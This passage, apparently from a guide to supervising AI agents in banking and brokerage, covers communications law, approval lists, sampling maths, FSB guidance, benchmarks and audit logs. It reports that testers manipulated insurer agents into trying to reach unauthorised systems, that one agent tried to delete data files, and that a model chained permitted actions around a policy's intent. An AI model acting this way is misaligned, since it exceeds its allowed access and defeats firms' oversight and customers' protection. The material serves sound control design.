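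The SEC took a similar view when it adopted its marketing rule for investment advisers in 2020. It said that adding an investor's name and other basic details to a mass mailing does not make it one-to-one communication. The rule does not cover brokers, but a broker that relied on small changes in wording would be taking a considerable risk.

The limit applies to *any* 30 calendar days, so a counter that resets each month can miss when the agent exceeds it. If the agent sends the bond fund message to 20 clients in the last week of March and 15 more in the first week of April, both monthly counts are below the limit, but 35 people have received the message within a fortnight. The firm also cannot solve this by seeking approval when the agent reaches the 26th client. A principal must approve a retail communication before its first use, so on a strict reading the first 25 messages needed approval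 too.

A firm can avoid most of this by grouping messages by the instruction and product behind them, regardless of wording. If an employee tells the agent to contact everyone with more than $20,000 in cash, software can count the recipients before the agent writes anything. The principal then approves a template, and the agent fills in only the permitted fields, such as the name and balance. If the agent can also rewrite the sentences, the principal has not approved what the clients receive. Similarly, FINRA's filing rules do not require a broker to refile a template if the only changes are newer statistics or certain other factual updates.

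Replies to clients who happen to ask the same question are harder to classify. After a fall in the market, 60 clients might ask within a week whether they should sell, and the agent might give them all much the same answer. The firm could fairly argue that each reply is correspondence, because each client asked separately. That argument is weaker if every reply recommends the same fund. A cautious firm would have a principal approve a standard answer to any question it expects many clients to ask.

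Investment advisers have more freedom. In 2019 the SEC proposed that a designated employee review most of their advertisements before use, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule. An adviser can therefore let an agent send promotional messages without prior approval, although the adviser remains liable if the messages mislead.

### Financial promotions in the UK

A UK firm must first decide whether a message is a financial promotion. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, this means an invitation or inducement, communicated in the course of business, to engage in investment activity. "Your ISA allowance resets on 6 April" is information. If the agent adds that the firm's own fund would be a good use of the allowance, the message is a promotion, even if only one customer receives it.

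The FCA does not require a licensed firm to have a named person approve each of its own promotions. The promotions must be fair, clear and not misleading, and the firm needs systems to ensure this. In its 2024 guidance on social media, the FCA said that each promotion must comply on its own. This requirement is hard to meet in a conversation, where an agent might explain a fund's risks in its third reply and praise the fund's returns in its ninth. The simplest safeguard is for conventional software to attach the risk warning to every reply that names a product.

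An unlicensed business generally needs a licensed firm to approve its promotions, and since February 2024 most firms have needed specific permission from the FCA to do this for others. FCA rules also prohibit a firm from approving a promotion for use in a personal visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". A typed conversation with an agent fits that description quite well, though a vendor could argue that a chat with a saved transcript is closer to an exchange of emails. If the prohibition applies, a vendor cannot make its sales chatbot lawful by having a bank approve the script. It would need its own licence or an exemption, or would have to stop the chatbot from promoting investments.

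Messages that promote nothing must still be fair, clear and not misleading. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to communicate in a way that retail customers can understand and to test important messages where appropriate. On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. According to the National Law Review, one firm had used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer, before using it. Other firms assumed that their AI's output was clear. The publication's 20 short case studies are illustrative and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

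### Telling customers that an AI is writing

General consumer law also applies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it in the UK, published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. The guidance says that a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the law it explains is.

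The CMA asks businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, but it does not ask businesses to label every automated message. A customer reminded to upload a passport scan will probably do the same thing whoever wrote the message, while someone who asks whether to take her pension early might want a second opinion if she knew that no adviser had seen her question. A firm that has to make this judgement thousands of times a day will find it easier to label all of the agent's messages.

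The EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context.

A label is of limited use unless the customer also knows what the agent can do. Lewis Silkin report that the FCA wants consumers to understand the AI's role, its limitations and what they can do if something goes wrong. When Meta launched Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of personal agents must present them in a way that matches how they work in practice, and that the terms should be clear about who is responsible for mistakes, so that customers are not surprised. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the regulator. A bank that offers customers its own assistant is in much the same position, so it should not advertise "help from our experts" if no expert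 reads the conversation.

The CMA also tells businesses to have a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions, but its examples are looser than the usual meaning of that term. For customer queries, it recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's replies and any complaints, which a firm can do after the messages have gone out. If the review reveals a problem, the CMA expects the firm to correct the agent's instructions or workflow quickly, especially where the agent deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers.

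### A route to a person

Some customers need help from a person, however well the agent writes. A firm could identify them as in the FCA's example, where a chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to refer customers to human advisers. The list might include a recent bereavement, the loss of a job or repeated confusion about the same charge. Because the list is live, staff can presumably add a sign as soon as they notice it, for instance when a new kind of fraud appears.

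If 2,000 customers a month show signs of vulnerability and the chatbot detects 80% of them, it misses 400. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to detect vulnerability without testing and safeguards. Customers therefore also need a way to reach a person that does not depend on the model, such as an always-visible button. The button only helps people who know they need help, so the list is still useful because it can identify some of those who would never press it.

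The Paypers reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice include firms that released automated customer journeys without enough testing. A journey is the whole sequence of steps a customer goes through, such as reporting a death and closing the account. Lewis Silkin adds that the FCA is particularly critical of inflexible journeys that create barriers for vulnerable people. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described the same problem in 2023, reporting that bank customers were getting stuck in loops of unhelpful chatbot replies.

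A firm can find this fault before real customers do by writing a few hundred test conversations and counting how many reach the right outcome. Testing single replies will not reveal it, because each reply can be polite and accurate even if the customer makes no progress. One test customer might say that her husband has died and that she does not have his account number, and the agent fails if it keeps asking her for it. Another might write in broken English or ask for a person three times in different words.

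### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involves Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

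Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him and that he could have found the correct policy through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given him false information on which he reasonably relied. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or a little over C$800 with interest and fees.

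The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology and would easily apply to a bank whose agent tells a saver that she can withdraw early without a penalty. The bank could not count on a link to the correct terms as a defence. It might have a better defence if the message told her to check whether a penalty applies before withdrawing, because she would then find it harder to show that she reasonably relied on the answer.

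No ruling against a bank, broker or insurer over a chatbot's answer has become similarly well known. This is weak evidence that their chatbots make fewer mistakes, because firms often settle small complaints with a refund, and many disputes go to an ombudsman or to arbitration, where they attract little attention.

In the nearest financial case, which involved people rather than AI agents, the US broker M1 Finance agreed in March 2024 to pay FINRA $850,000 over posts by social media influencers it had paid to promote it, without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA found that some of the posts were not fair and balanced, and that the firm had not reviewed or approved the posts before use. The posts were retail communications under Rule 2210, even though the influencers wrote them in their own words. A broker that lets an AI agent write promotions for large numbers of clients could face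 the same charge.

### What a clean sample shows

Moffatt's claim was small because it concerned one customer. An agent can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of people before anyone complains, so a firm that lets it send messages without review needs to know how often those messages break the rules. Firms usually estimate this by having staff read a random sample.

Suppose an agent sends 50,000 messages a month, and staff read 300 chosen at random and find no breach. If the true share of messages in breach is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

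(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a sample contains no breaches, dividing 3 by its size gives a rough upper limit on the breach rate. For a sample of 300 messages, that limit is 1 per cent, or about 500 breaches in 50,000 messages a month. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but numbers much above 500 are unlikely.

| Messages read, none in breach | 95% upper limit | Breaches this still allows in 50,000 messages | Staff time at two minutes each |
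|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 100 hours |

Finding one breach among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 messages. The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every breach they read. If they miss half, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit at about 1,000 breaches instead of 500.

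The timing of the review also matters. Suppose someone updates the agent's instructions one morning, and it then quotes the wrong fee in 400 of that day's roughly 1,670 messages. A sample of 300 drawn at the end of the month would probably include at least one of them, but by then customers would have had the wrong fee for weeks. If staff spent the same total time reading ten random messages each day, they would have about a 94% chance of seeing the error that day.

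### Looking for rare, serious errors

Random sampling is good at finding common faults, such as a wrong fee, but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose five of the 50,000 messages contain a serious error, such as telling a widow that she has no claim to her late husband's savings. A random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including even one of the five. If the agent makes five such errors every month, 60 customers will have received one after a year, and the firm will have only about a 30% chance of having seen any of the errors.

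The firm could read far more messages, but it would do better to look where serious errors are most likely. In targeted sampling, software selects messages by their features, and staff read those. Useful features include:

- a product name, a forecast or a word such as "guaranteed"
- a mention of death, debt, illness or divorce
- a customer who asked for a person and did not reach one
- a tool call that failed shortly before the agent replied
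- a language in which the firm has tested the agent very little

If this selection yields 1,000 messages containing four of the five serious errors, staff who read 300 of those messages in the same ten hours as before have about a 76% chance of finding at least one error. They would see all four if they read all 1,000, but they would still miss the fifth, which had none of the chosen features and could be found only through the random sample or a complaint.

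A targeted sample cannot show how often the agent goes wrong overall. If staff find 12 breaches in 300 targeted messages, the rate among all 50,000 is not 4%, because the software picked out the risky ones. A firm therefore needs both targeted and random samples, and both draw on the same staff time. If it splits its 300 readings equally and finds no breaches in the 150 random messages, there could still be up to about 1,000 breaches a month, and the chance of finding one of the four serious errors falls from 76% to about 48%.

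The same features can trigger a check before a message goes out. If 1,000 messages a month were held for a person to read, the reading would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, and 2% of replies would be delayed. A widow asking about her husband's savings is much better off waiting an hour for a correct answer than getting a wrong one immediately.

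## Deciding which actions need approval

A firm has to decide in advance which of its agent's actions a person must approve. This usually produces three lists: actions the agent may take alone, actions that wait for approval, and actions it may never take. In June 2026 the FSB suggested a similar division in its draft sound practices for AI. Some actions would be off limits, and others would need approval because they are high-risk or go beyond the task people originally set.

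The lists should name actions, not tools. An agent uses the same email tool to remind a client about a meeting and to recommend a fund, so a firm that puts "send email" on one list will either delay reminders or let recommendations go out without approval. The software that executes the agent's tool calls has to check their contents, such as the template, the recipient and any sum of money. Limits on money also need a running total. If the agent may refund up to £50 without approval, it could give the same customer nine refunds of £45, a total of £405, without anyone approving them.

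### The criteria

Four criteria do most of the sorting:

- Size of harm: how much the customer, the firm or anyone else could lose from one wrong action.
- Reversibility: whether the firm can undo the action, and at what cost.
- Time to discovery: how long an error would probably go unnoticed.
- Legal effect: whether the action creates or ends a right, and whether a law forbids it or requires a person to decide.

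How easily a firm can reverse an error depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A wrongly opened account is easy to close until money moves through it. If software blocks payments on new accounts for two days and a second check runs in that time, the agent can open accounts without approval at little risk, which shortens the firm's approval list.

Both criteria are measurable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in its response to the FSB's draft, proposed measuring the time needed to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile wrong actions. A firm could enter 20 wrong addresses in a test system and count the days until staff notice them. The result would be more informative than a risk rating of "medium" agreed among managers.

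A firm can start with the law, which settles some cases outright. Actions that could do serious harm and would be hard to undo then go on the approval list. For the rest, the firm can compare the cost of review with the loss it would prevent. This method is better than scoring each criterion from 1 to 5 and adding up the points, because a total can hide the one feature that matters. For example, a large payment to the wrong person might get a moderate score because the error shows up the same day, even though the money is already gone.

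### Eleven actions sorted

The table applies the criteria to a hypothetical firm.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the firm undo it? | When the error shows | Legal effect | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an applicant for a missing document | Short delay | Yes | Days | None | Alone |
| Open an account with payments blocked | Small until the block ends | Yes | Days, if a second check runs | Contract with the client | Alone; approval in the EU from July 2027 |
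| Clear a sanctions alert because the names differ | Large | Not once money moves | Perhaps never | Possible sanctions breach | Approval |
| Refuse an applicant | No account | Partly | Only if the applicant complains | Limits on automated decisions in the UK and EU | Approval |
| Return a deposit while a sanctions match is unresolved | Large | No | Perhaps at the next audit | Possible breach of an asset freeze | Barred |
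| Run a projection from the client's own answers | None until someone uses it | Yes | When someone checks the plan | None | Alone |
| Send a personal recommendation | Large | Not once the client acts | Years | Suitability or best-interest duties | Approval |
| Place an order for a recommended fund | Large | Only at the new price | Days | Binding trade | Approval |
| Quote a fee from the published list | Small | Yes, with a correction | Weeks | Firm may have to honour it | Alone |
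| Tell a bereaved customer what she can claim | Large for her | Only if someone notices | Perhaps never | Possible misrepresentation | Approval |
| Tell a client that the firm has reported a suspicion about her | A failed investigation | No | Perhaps never | Often a criminal offence | Barred |

Some of these entries are debatable. In the US, the EU and the UK, a firm with good evidence about its agent could let it send the simplest recommendations without approval. The table is stricter because the possible harm is large and appears late. The agent can quote fees without approval because the sums are small and checking a daily sample of messages would soon reveal a wrong quote.

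An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough to bar an action, so software outside the model has to block it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer, which the FSB included as a case study. Testers could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

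### When review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the average loss from a wrong action and *C* the cost of one review. Review pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's actions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each review costs £4, or about seven minutes of staff time at £35 an hour. If a wrong action loses £2,000, a review saves £6 on average (0.005 × 0.6 × £2,000), which is more than it costs, but if the loss is £50, it saves only £0.15. The break-even loss is the cost of a review divided by the proportion of actions that are wrong and caught, which here is £4 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about £1,333.

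The estimated loss from an error should include what the customer loses, even if she never claims it back. A firm that counts only its own compensation payments will require approval for too few actions, especially where customers rarely notice errors.

The £2,000 case is also quite close. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.25%, or if reviewers caught only 30% of errors, a review would save only £3, less than it costs. Catch rates are often lower than managers expect, so a firm should not just assume 60%. Reviewers also block some correct actions. If they block 1% of these, and each costs £100 in delay and complaints, the real cost of a review is about £5.

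Review can be worth its cost even if errors are very rare, when the possible loss is large. In the earlier screening example, 10,000 applicants produced about 200 false sanctions alerts and 9 or 10 true ones. If Gemma handled them at the rates in Huyut's test, about one in 1,350 of the alerts it cleared would concern a listed person. Checking every cleared alert would save money on average if admitting a listed person cost more than about £9,000, and sanctions penalties can be far higher.

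Staff would then be reading nearly all the alerts again, so the model would save little work. If the fixed rule first cleared the alerts where dates of birth plainly conflict, only about 45 alerts per 10,000 applicants would be left, including the true ones. A person could then decide each one with the help of the model's notes.

### What the rule leaves out

A firm cannot use the rule to remove an approval that the law requires. A Hong Kong firm must review all investment advice from a language model, even if errors would cause only small losses. From July 2027, EU firms will need meaningful human intervention whenever they accept or refuse a client. A firm also cannot just add the expected fine to the losses in the formula, because a regulator that finds a deliberate breach can impose a much heavier penalty or withdraw the firm's licence.

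The rule also treats errors as independent, but an agent's errors often occur in clusters. An agent with an average error rate of 0.5% might get one action in 200 wrong every day, or it might make no errors for 199 days and then get every action wrong on the 200th, after someone changes its instructions. If it takes 300 actions a day and each error loses £50, that one day costs £15,000.

By the rule, nobody should review £50 actions. But if an employee reads the first ten actions each day, she will almost certainly spot the fault on the bad day and stop the agent, which saves about £14,500. Her reviews cost £8,000 over the 200 days, whereas reviewing all 60,000 actions would cost £240,000. Correlated errors are therefore a good reason to read a small sample every day, even where approving each action would waste money. The sample won't help if the error looks so plausible that she misses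 it ten times in a row.

Losing £50 is an annoyance to many customers, but for someone with £60 left until payday it can mean a missed bill and a penalty charge. A separate rule for vulnerable customers, such as requiring approval for any action that takes money from someone who has shown signs of hardship, works better than counting their losses several times over. At the rates above, a firm would have to multiply a £50 loss by about 27 to justify the cost of review.

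### Estimating the error rate before release

A new agent has no record from which to estimate *p*, so the firm has to test it. One method is to replay closed cases. The agent works through last year's applications using stored search results, with no power to act, and the firm compares its decisions with those staff made. Staff make mistakes too, so a second expert should review each disagreement before the firm counts it as the agent's error.

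Closed cases contain few examples of rare events, such as a forged passport or a client who changes her mind halfway through. A firm can write test cases for these, although faults in the test cases can distort the results, as they did in Huyut's experiment. The firm can also run the agent in "shadow mode" on current cases, where staff do the work while software records the agent's tool calls without executing them. Shadow mode gives the most realistic error rate for onboarding, but it cannot show how a customer would have replied to a message the agent never sent.

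The FSB's draft also listed a form of testing in which people try to make an agent act outside its limits. This works well for finding faults but gives a poor measure of *p*, because the testers choose the hardest inputs they can think of.

The number of tests needed depends on the possible loss. If an agent makes no errors in *n* random test cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, as in the message samples. Putting this limit into the decision rule shows how many error-free cases a firm would need before it could safely conclude that review is not worth its cost:

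*n* > 3 × *c* × *L* ÷ *C*.

With the same 60% catch rate and £4 review, the numbers are:

| Loss from a wrong action | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|
| £50 | 23 |
| £2,000 | 900 |
| £50,000 | 22,500 |

Few firms could prepare 22,500 realistic cases of one type of action before launch. An agent whose mistakes could cause such large losses should therefore need human approval at first. The reviewers' corrections then provide further evidence of its error rate, but the firm has to allow for the errors they miss. If reviewers correct 0.3% of actions and catch 60% of errors, the true error rate is about 0.5%.

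After any change to the model, prompt or tools, the firm should repeat at least part of the test before it lets the agent continue alone.

### Benchmarks for customer service and banking

A firm can use public benchmarks to get a rough idea of how often agents fail at this kind of work. The best known is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. An agent receives a written policy and tools for changing a shop's or airline's database, then talks to a customer simulated by another language model. Software then compares the final database with the correct result. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average.

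Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. This matters to a bank because hundreds of customers may make the same request, and each expects the right answer.

Comparing an agent's average success rate with its pass^8 score (the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task) shows whether its errors are random or concentrated in certain types of request. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time across ten types of request. One fails at random on any type, so its pass^8 is about 43% (0.9^8). The other always succeeds on nine types and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to supervise, because the firm can send the tenth type to staff and let the agent handle the rest alone.

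Newer models do far better on these tasks. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 92% of the retail tasks in a later version of the benchmark. If 8% of actions in a bank were wrong, the break-even loss in the decision rule would fall from £1,333 to about £83. However, some failed tasks do no harm because the agent does nothing.

Banking tasks have proved harder. In March 2026 Sierra's researchers added a version in which the agent serves a financial company's customers and must find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. The best model they tested completed about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt, and fewer consistently over repeated attempts. Models released since then may do much better, but the gap suggests that a high score for following a short policy is weak evidence that an agent will do well when it has to find the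 right policy first.

It is sometimes unclear what a benchmark should count as an error. In one airline task, a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy did not allow. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket to a higher class and then changed the flight, and the policy permitted both steps. The benchmark counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal. Whether or not a bank would welcome such help, it should test sequences of permitted actions as well as single ones, because an agent that is allowed to raise a card limit and to approve payments within that limit can in effect approve any payment.

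### How errors accumulate

Small error rates at each step add up over a task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. To get all ten right 99% of the time, it would need about 99.9% accuracy at each step.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each of 200 steps had a 99% chance of success, the agent would finish without error only about 13% of the time. Real agents often do better because they can notice a failed tool call and try again.

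Where approvals are placed therefore matters as well as how many there are. In the ten-step task, with a 99% success rate per step, about 9.6% of results contain an error. One approval at the end, with a 60% catch rate, reduces this to about 3.8%. Adding a second approval after the fifth step would reduce it to about 2.7%, if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If an error costs £2,000, the second approval saves about £22 per task and costs another £4. It might also raise the catch rate, since each reviewer has only five steps to read.

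A second review loses most of its benefit if the second reviewer relies on the first one's approval. A firm can reduce this problem by having the second reviewer check the original documents instead of the agent's summary.

### AI Live Testing

In the United Kingdom, firms can test an AI system on real customers with help from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its AI Live Testing programme is for firms that are ready to use a system in the market, while earlier experiments belong in its Supercharged Sandbox. In AI Live Testing, the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, work with each firm on how to evaluate the system, what could go wrong and how to monitor it after launch. The first group of firms, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows.

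For a firm with an onboarding agent, the main benefit is probably getting an outside opinion on its tests before it removes any approval requirement. But the firms that volunteer are likely to be better prepared than average, so their experience may make safe deployment look easier than it is.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA drew on Live Testing for its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice. The National Law Review reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. The FCA's examples of good practice include setting a clear risk appetite, or how much risk the firm will accept, to guide where and how it uses AI. For the decision rule, this means that somebody with authority has to agree to the estimates of *p*, *c* and *L* and sign the resulting approval lists.

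### The FSB's sound practices

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. Four of the 12 practices cover organisation-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing AI from the first risk assessment onwards. The practices are voluntary, and DIGIT reports that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that, under one FSB practice, the intensity of human oversight should depend on the importance and risk of each use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants clear, risk-based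 triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

An approval trigger can depend on the circumstances as well as the type of action. A firm might let its agent open low-risk accounts with payments blocked, but require approval if a register is offline, if two documents conflict or if the agent has already opened 200 accounts that day. Using triggers that conventional software can check is safer than asking the model whether it is unsure, because a model can report high confidence when it is wrong.

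The FSB described six forms of oversight in its June draft. Three put a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. A fourth, "AI in the loop", uses software to monitor the agent and alert people to problems. The other two are a kill switch, which stops or limits the system, and contestability, which lets a customer appeal against a result. These forms work at different times, so a firm can combine them. For example, a refused applicant needs a way to appeal even if a person approved the refusal.

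AI monitoring is attractive when an agent takes hundreds of steps, but the decision rule applies to it too. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may well miss the same errors, and its catch rate will be lowest where the firm most needs it. The FSB added in the draft that people and institutions remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

The draft was more specific about money. It suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a set value, and that a person carry out payments instead of the agent having direct access to payment systems. It also proposed triggers for changing the form of oversight as performance changes, so a firm could return an action to the approval list if the action's error rate doubled.

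#### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The June draft recommended that firms with growing numbers of agents adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this idea from the final version. The replacement text, quoted by CNA, says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

The change is sensible. Managers usually extend a person's responsibilities step by step, and an employee who has handled small refunds well for six months can probably be trusted with larger ones, since she understands what refunds are for. An agent with the same record might fail on its first refund in a foreign currency. An agent can also change overnight. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new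 tools or receive new prompts. Some personnel controls are still useful, such as giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs.

#### Responses to the consultation

The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain and several AI companies among the respondents. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, welcomed the work but wanted the text to stay principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and not become prescriptive. JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the FSB's approach.

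Banks have an obvious interest in flexible guidance, but they also have a good argument for it. A fixed international list of actions that need approval would soon be out of date, and it would treat a refund of £5 like one of £5,000. Principles are more flexible, but two banks can read the same ones and reach opposite conclusions about who may refuse an applicant. The FSB kept the practices voluntary, as the industry wanted, but became firmer about agents.

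Some regulators had seemed to be moving the other way. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. The two positions are compatible if approval applies only to the riskier actions. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Star, 2026) reported in June that the FSB was concerned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene.

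Voluntary guidance can still affect a firm's next inspection. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which discusses the draft, Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own controls with them. A firm that lets its agent refuse applicants without human approval should therefore expect to explain why.

### Singapore and the United States

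The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one on impact, complexity and reliance. Controls such as testing and human oversight would be stricter for higher-rated uses.

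Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI, including how much the AI does without a person, so human approval affects the rating. An agent that drafts letters for an adviser to check would rate lower than the same agent sending them alone, so a firm that removes an approval point should repeat its risk assessment. The lower rating would be misleading if the adviser approved every letter without reading it. How well a firm follows MAS guidelines can affect the authority's view of its risk, although the guidelines are not law.

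Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which covers the wider digital economy, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This recommendation is close to the criteria above, but each firm must decide what counts as high-stakes.

In the United States, the banking regulators' current guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The 2011 guidance it replaced defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a credit score easily but fits an agent that writes a letter or closes an application poorly.

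US banks must still manage the risks of their agents under their general duty to operate safely and soundly, and brokers must still follow FINRA's supervision rules. Banks can also borrow from established model risk practice, especially the principle that people who did not build a system should test it and have enough authority to block its release.

The exclusion leaves a gap when an agent uses a conventional model as a tool. Suppose an onboarding agent calls a credit-scoring model to decide whether a new client can have an overdraft. The bank validates the scoring model carefully because the guidance covers it, but the guidance excludes the agent that chooses which income figure to enter. If the agent enters the household's income instead of the applicant's, even a well-tested model will return the wrong score. The bank should test the two together and require approval for the overdraft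 until it knows how often the agent enters the wrong figure.

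## Recording what the agent did

A bank can find out that its agent entered the household's income instead of the applicant's only if it has kept the figure the agent sent to the scoring model. It also needs records of where the agent found that figure, what instructions the agent had and who approved the overdraft. An audit trail is a set of records complete enough for an outsider, such as an examiner or an ombudsman, to reconstruct a case. Firms need one for employees' work too, but they can also ask an employee what she did and why. An agent's account of its reasons is much weaker evidence, and running the agent again may give a different result, so the firm depends more on what it recorded at the time.

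### What the log must hold

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each entry in an agent's event log. The fields cover the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what the software executed, what changed as a result, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. Logging the proposed and executed actions separately helps locate faults. If the agent proposed a two-day block on payments and the ledger applied none, the error lies in the software between them.

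For client-facing work, an outsider would need at least the following:

- the instruction the agent received
- the client's data as they stood at the time
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools
- every tool call, with the values sent and the result returned
- the rule the agent applied, and its version
- who approved the action, when, and what their screen displayed
- the exact text the client received

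Firms can easily fail to keep a record of the client data the agent used and of what the approver saw on screen. If the log only links to the client's profile and the client later moves house, the link will show the new address instead of the one the agent used. Approval records often contain only a name and a time, so Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the prompt that the approver saw.

A log with separate fields is also easier to search than free text. In tests on artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for events in which a safety control had intervened. Every result from the structured log was relevant, compared with about one in 77 from a plain text search.

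### One application as a log

In a hypothetical case, Anna Novak applies for an account with a UK broker. The broker's agent finds a possible sanctions match, and a compliance officer, Ms Hale, has to approve clearing it.

| No. | Time | Written by | What the entry holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Application website | Form with her name, address and birth date, 14 June 1987 | What did she tell the firm? |
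| 2 | 09:00:03 | Agent software | Instruction version 12, model version, permitted tools | What was the agent's task? |
| 3 | 09:00:09 | Identity tool | Passport accepted; name and birth date match the form | Did the firm verify her identity? |
| 4 | 09:00:14 | Screening service | Search terms, one possible match, and the full list entry as it stood that day | What did the firm know about the match? |
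| 5 | 09:00:21 | Agent software | Proposal to clear the match because the birth dates conflict, under rule 4.2 of policy version 7 | Which rule did the agent apply? |
| 6 | 09:14:40 | Approval system | Copy of the screen that Ms Hale opened | What did the approver see? |
| 7 | 09:16:05 | Approval system | Ms Hale's approval | Who approved it, and when? |
| 8 | 09:16:07 | Agent software | Call to the risk-rating tool; result "low" under table version 3 | Why did she get only standard checks? |
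| 9 | 09:16:10 | Account ledger | Account opened, payments blocked for two days | What changed? |
| 10 | 09:16:12 | Email server | Full text of the welcome message and proof of delivery | What did the firm tell her? |

Four months later, the broker learns that its client is the person on the list, who has used two dates of birth, one in 1961 and the other 14 June 1987. Entry 4 shows that the list already contained both dates that morning, so the agent overlooked the second one. Entry 6 shows that Ms Hale's screen displayed only the first date, with the rest of the list entry behind a "show more" link, so the broker knows to correct the screen as well as the agent.

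Without entry 6, the other nine entries would still show who approved the clearance, when, and under which rule. But nobody could tell whether Ms Hale saw the second date, and she is unlikely to remember one file after four months. She might have ignored a clear warning or never received one, so the broker would not know whether to retrain her or redesign the screen. The broker would also not know when she opened the file, and so could not calculate that she had it open for 85 seconds.

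### Hash chains

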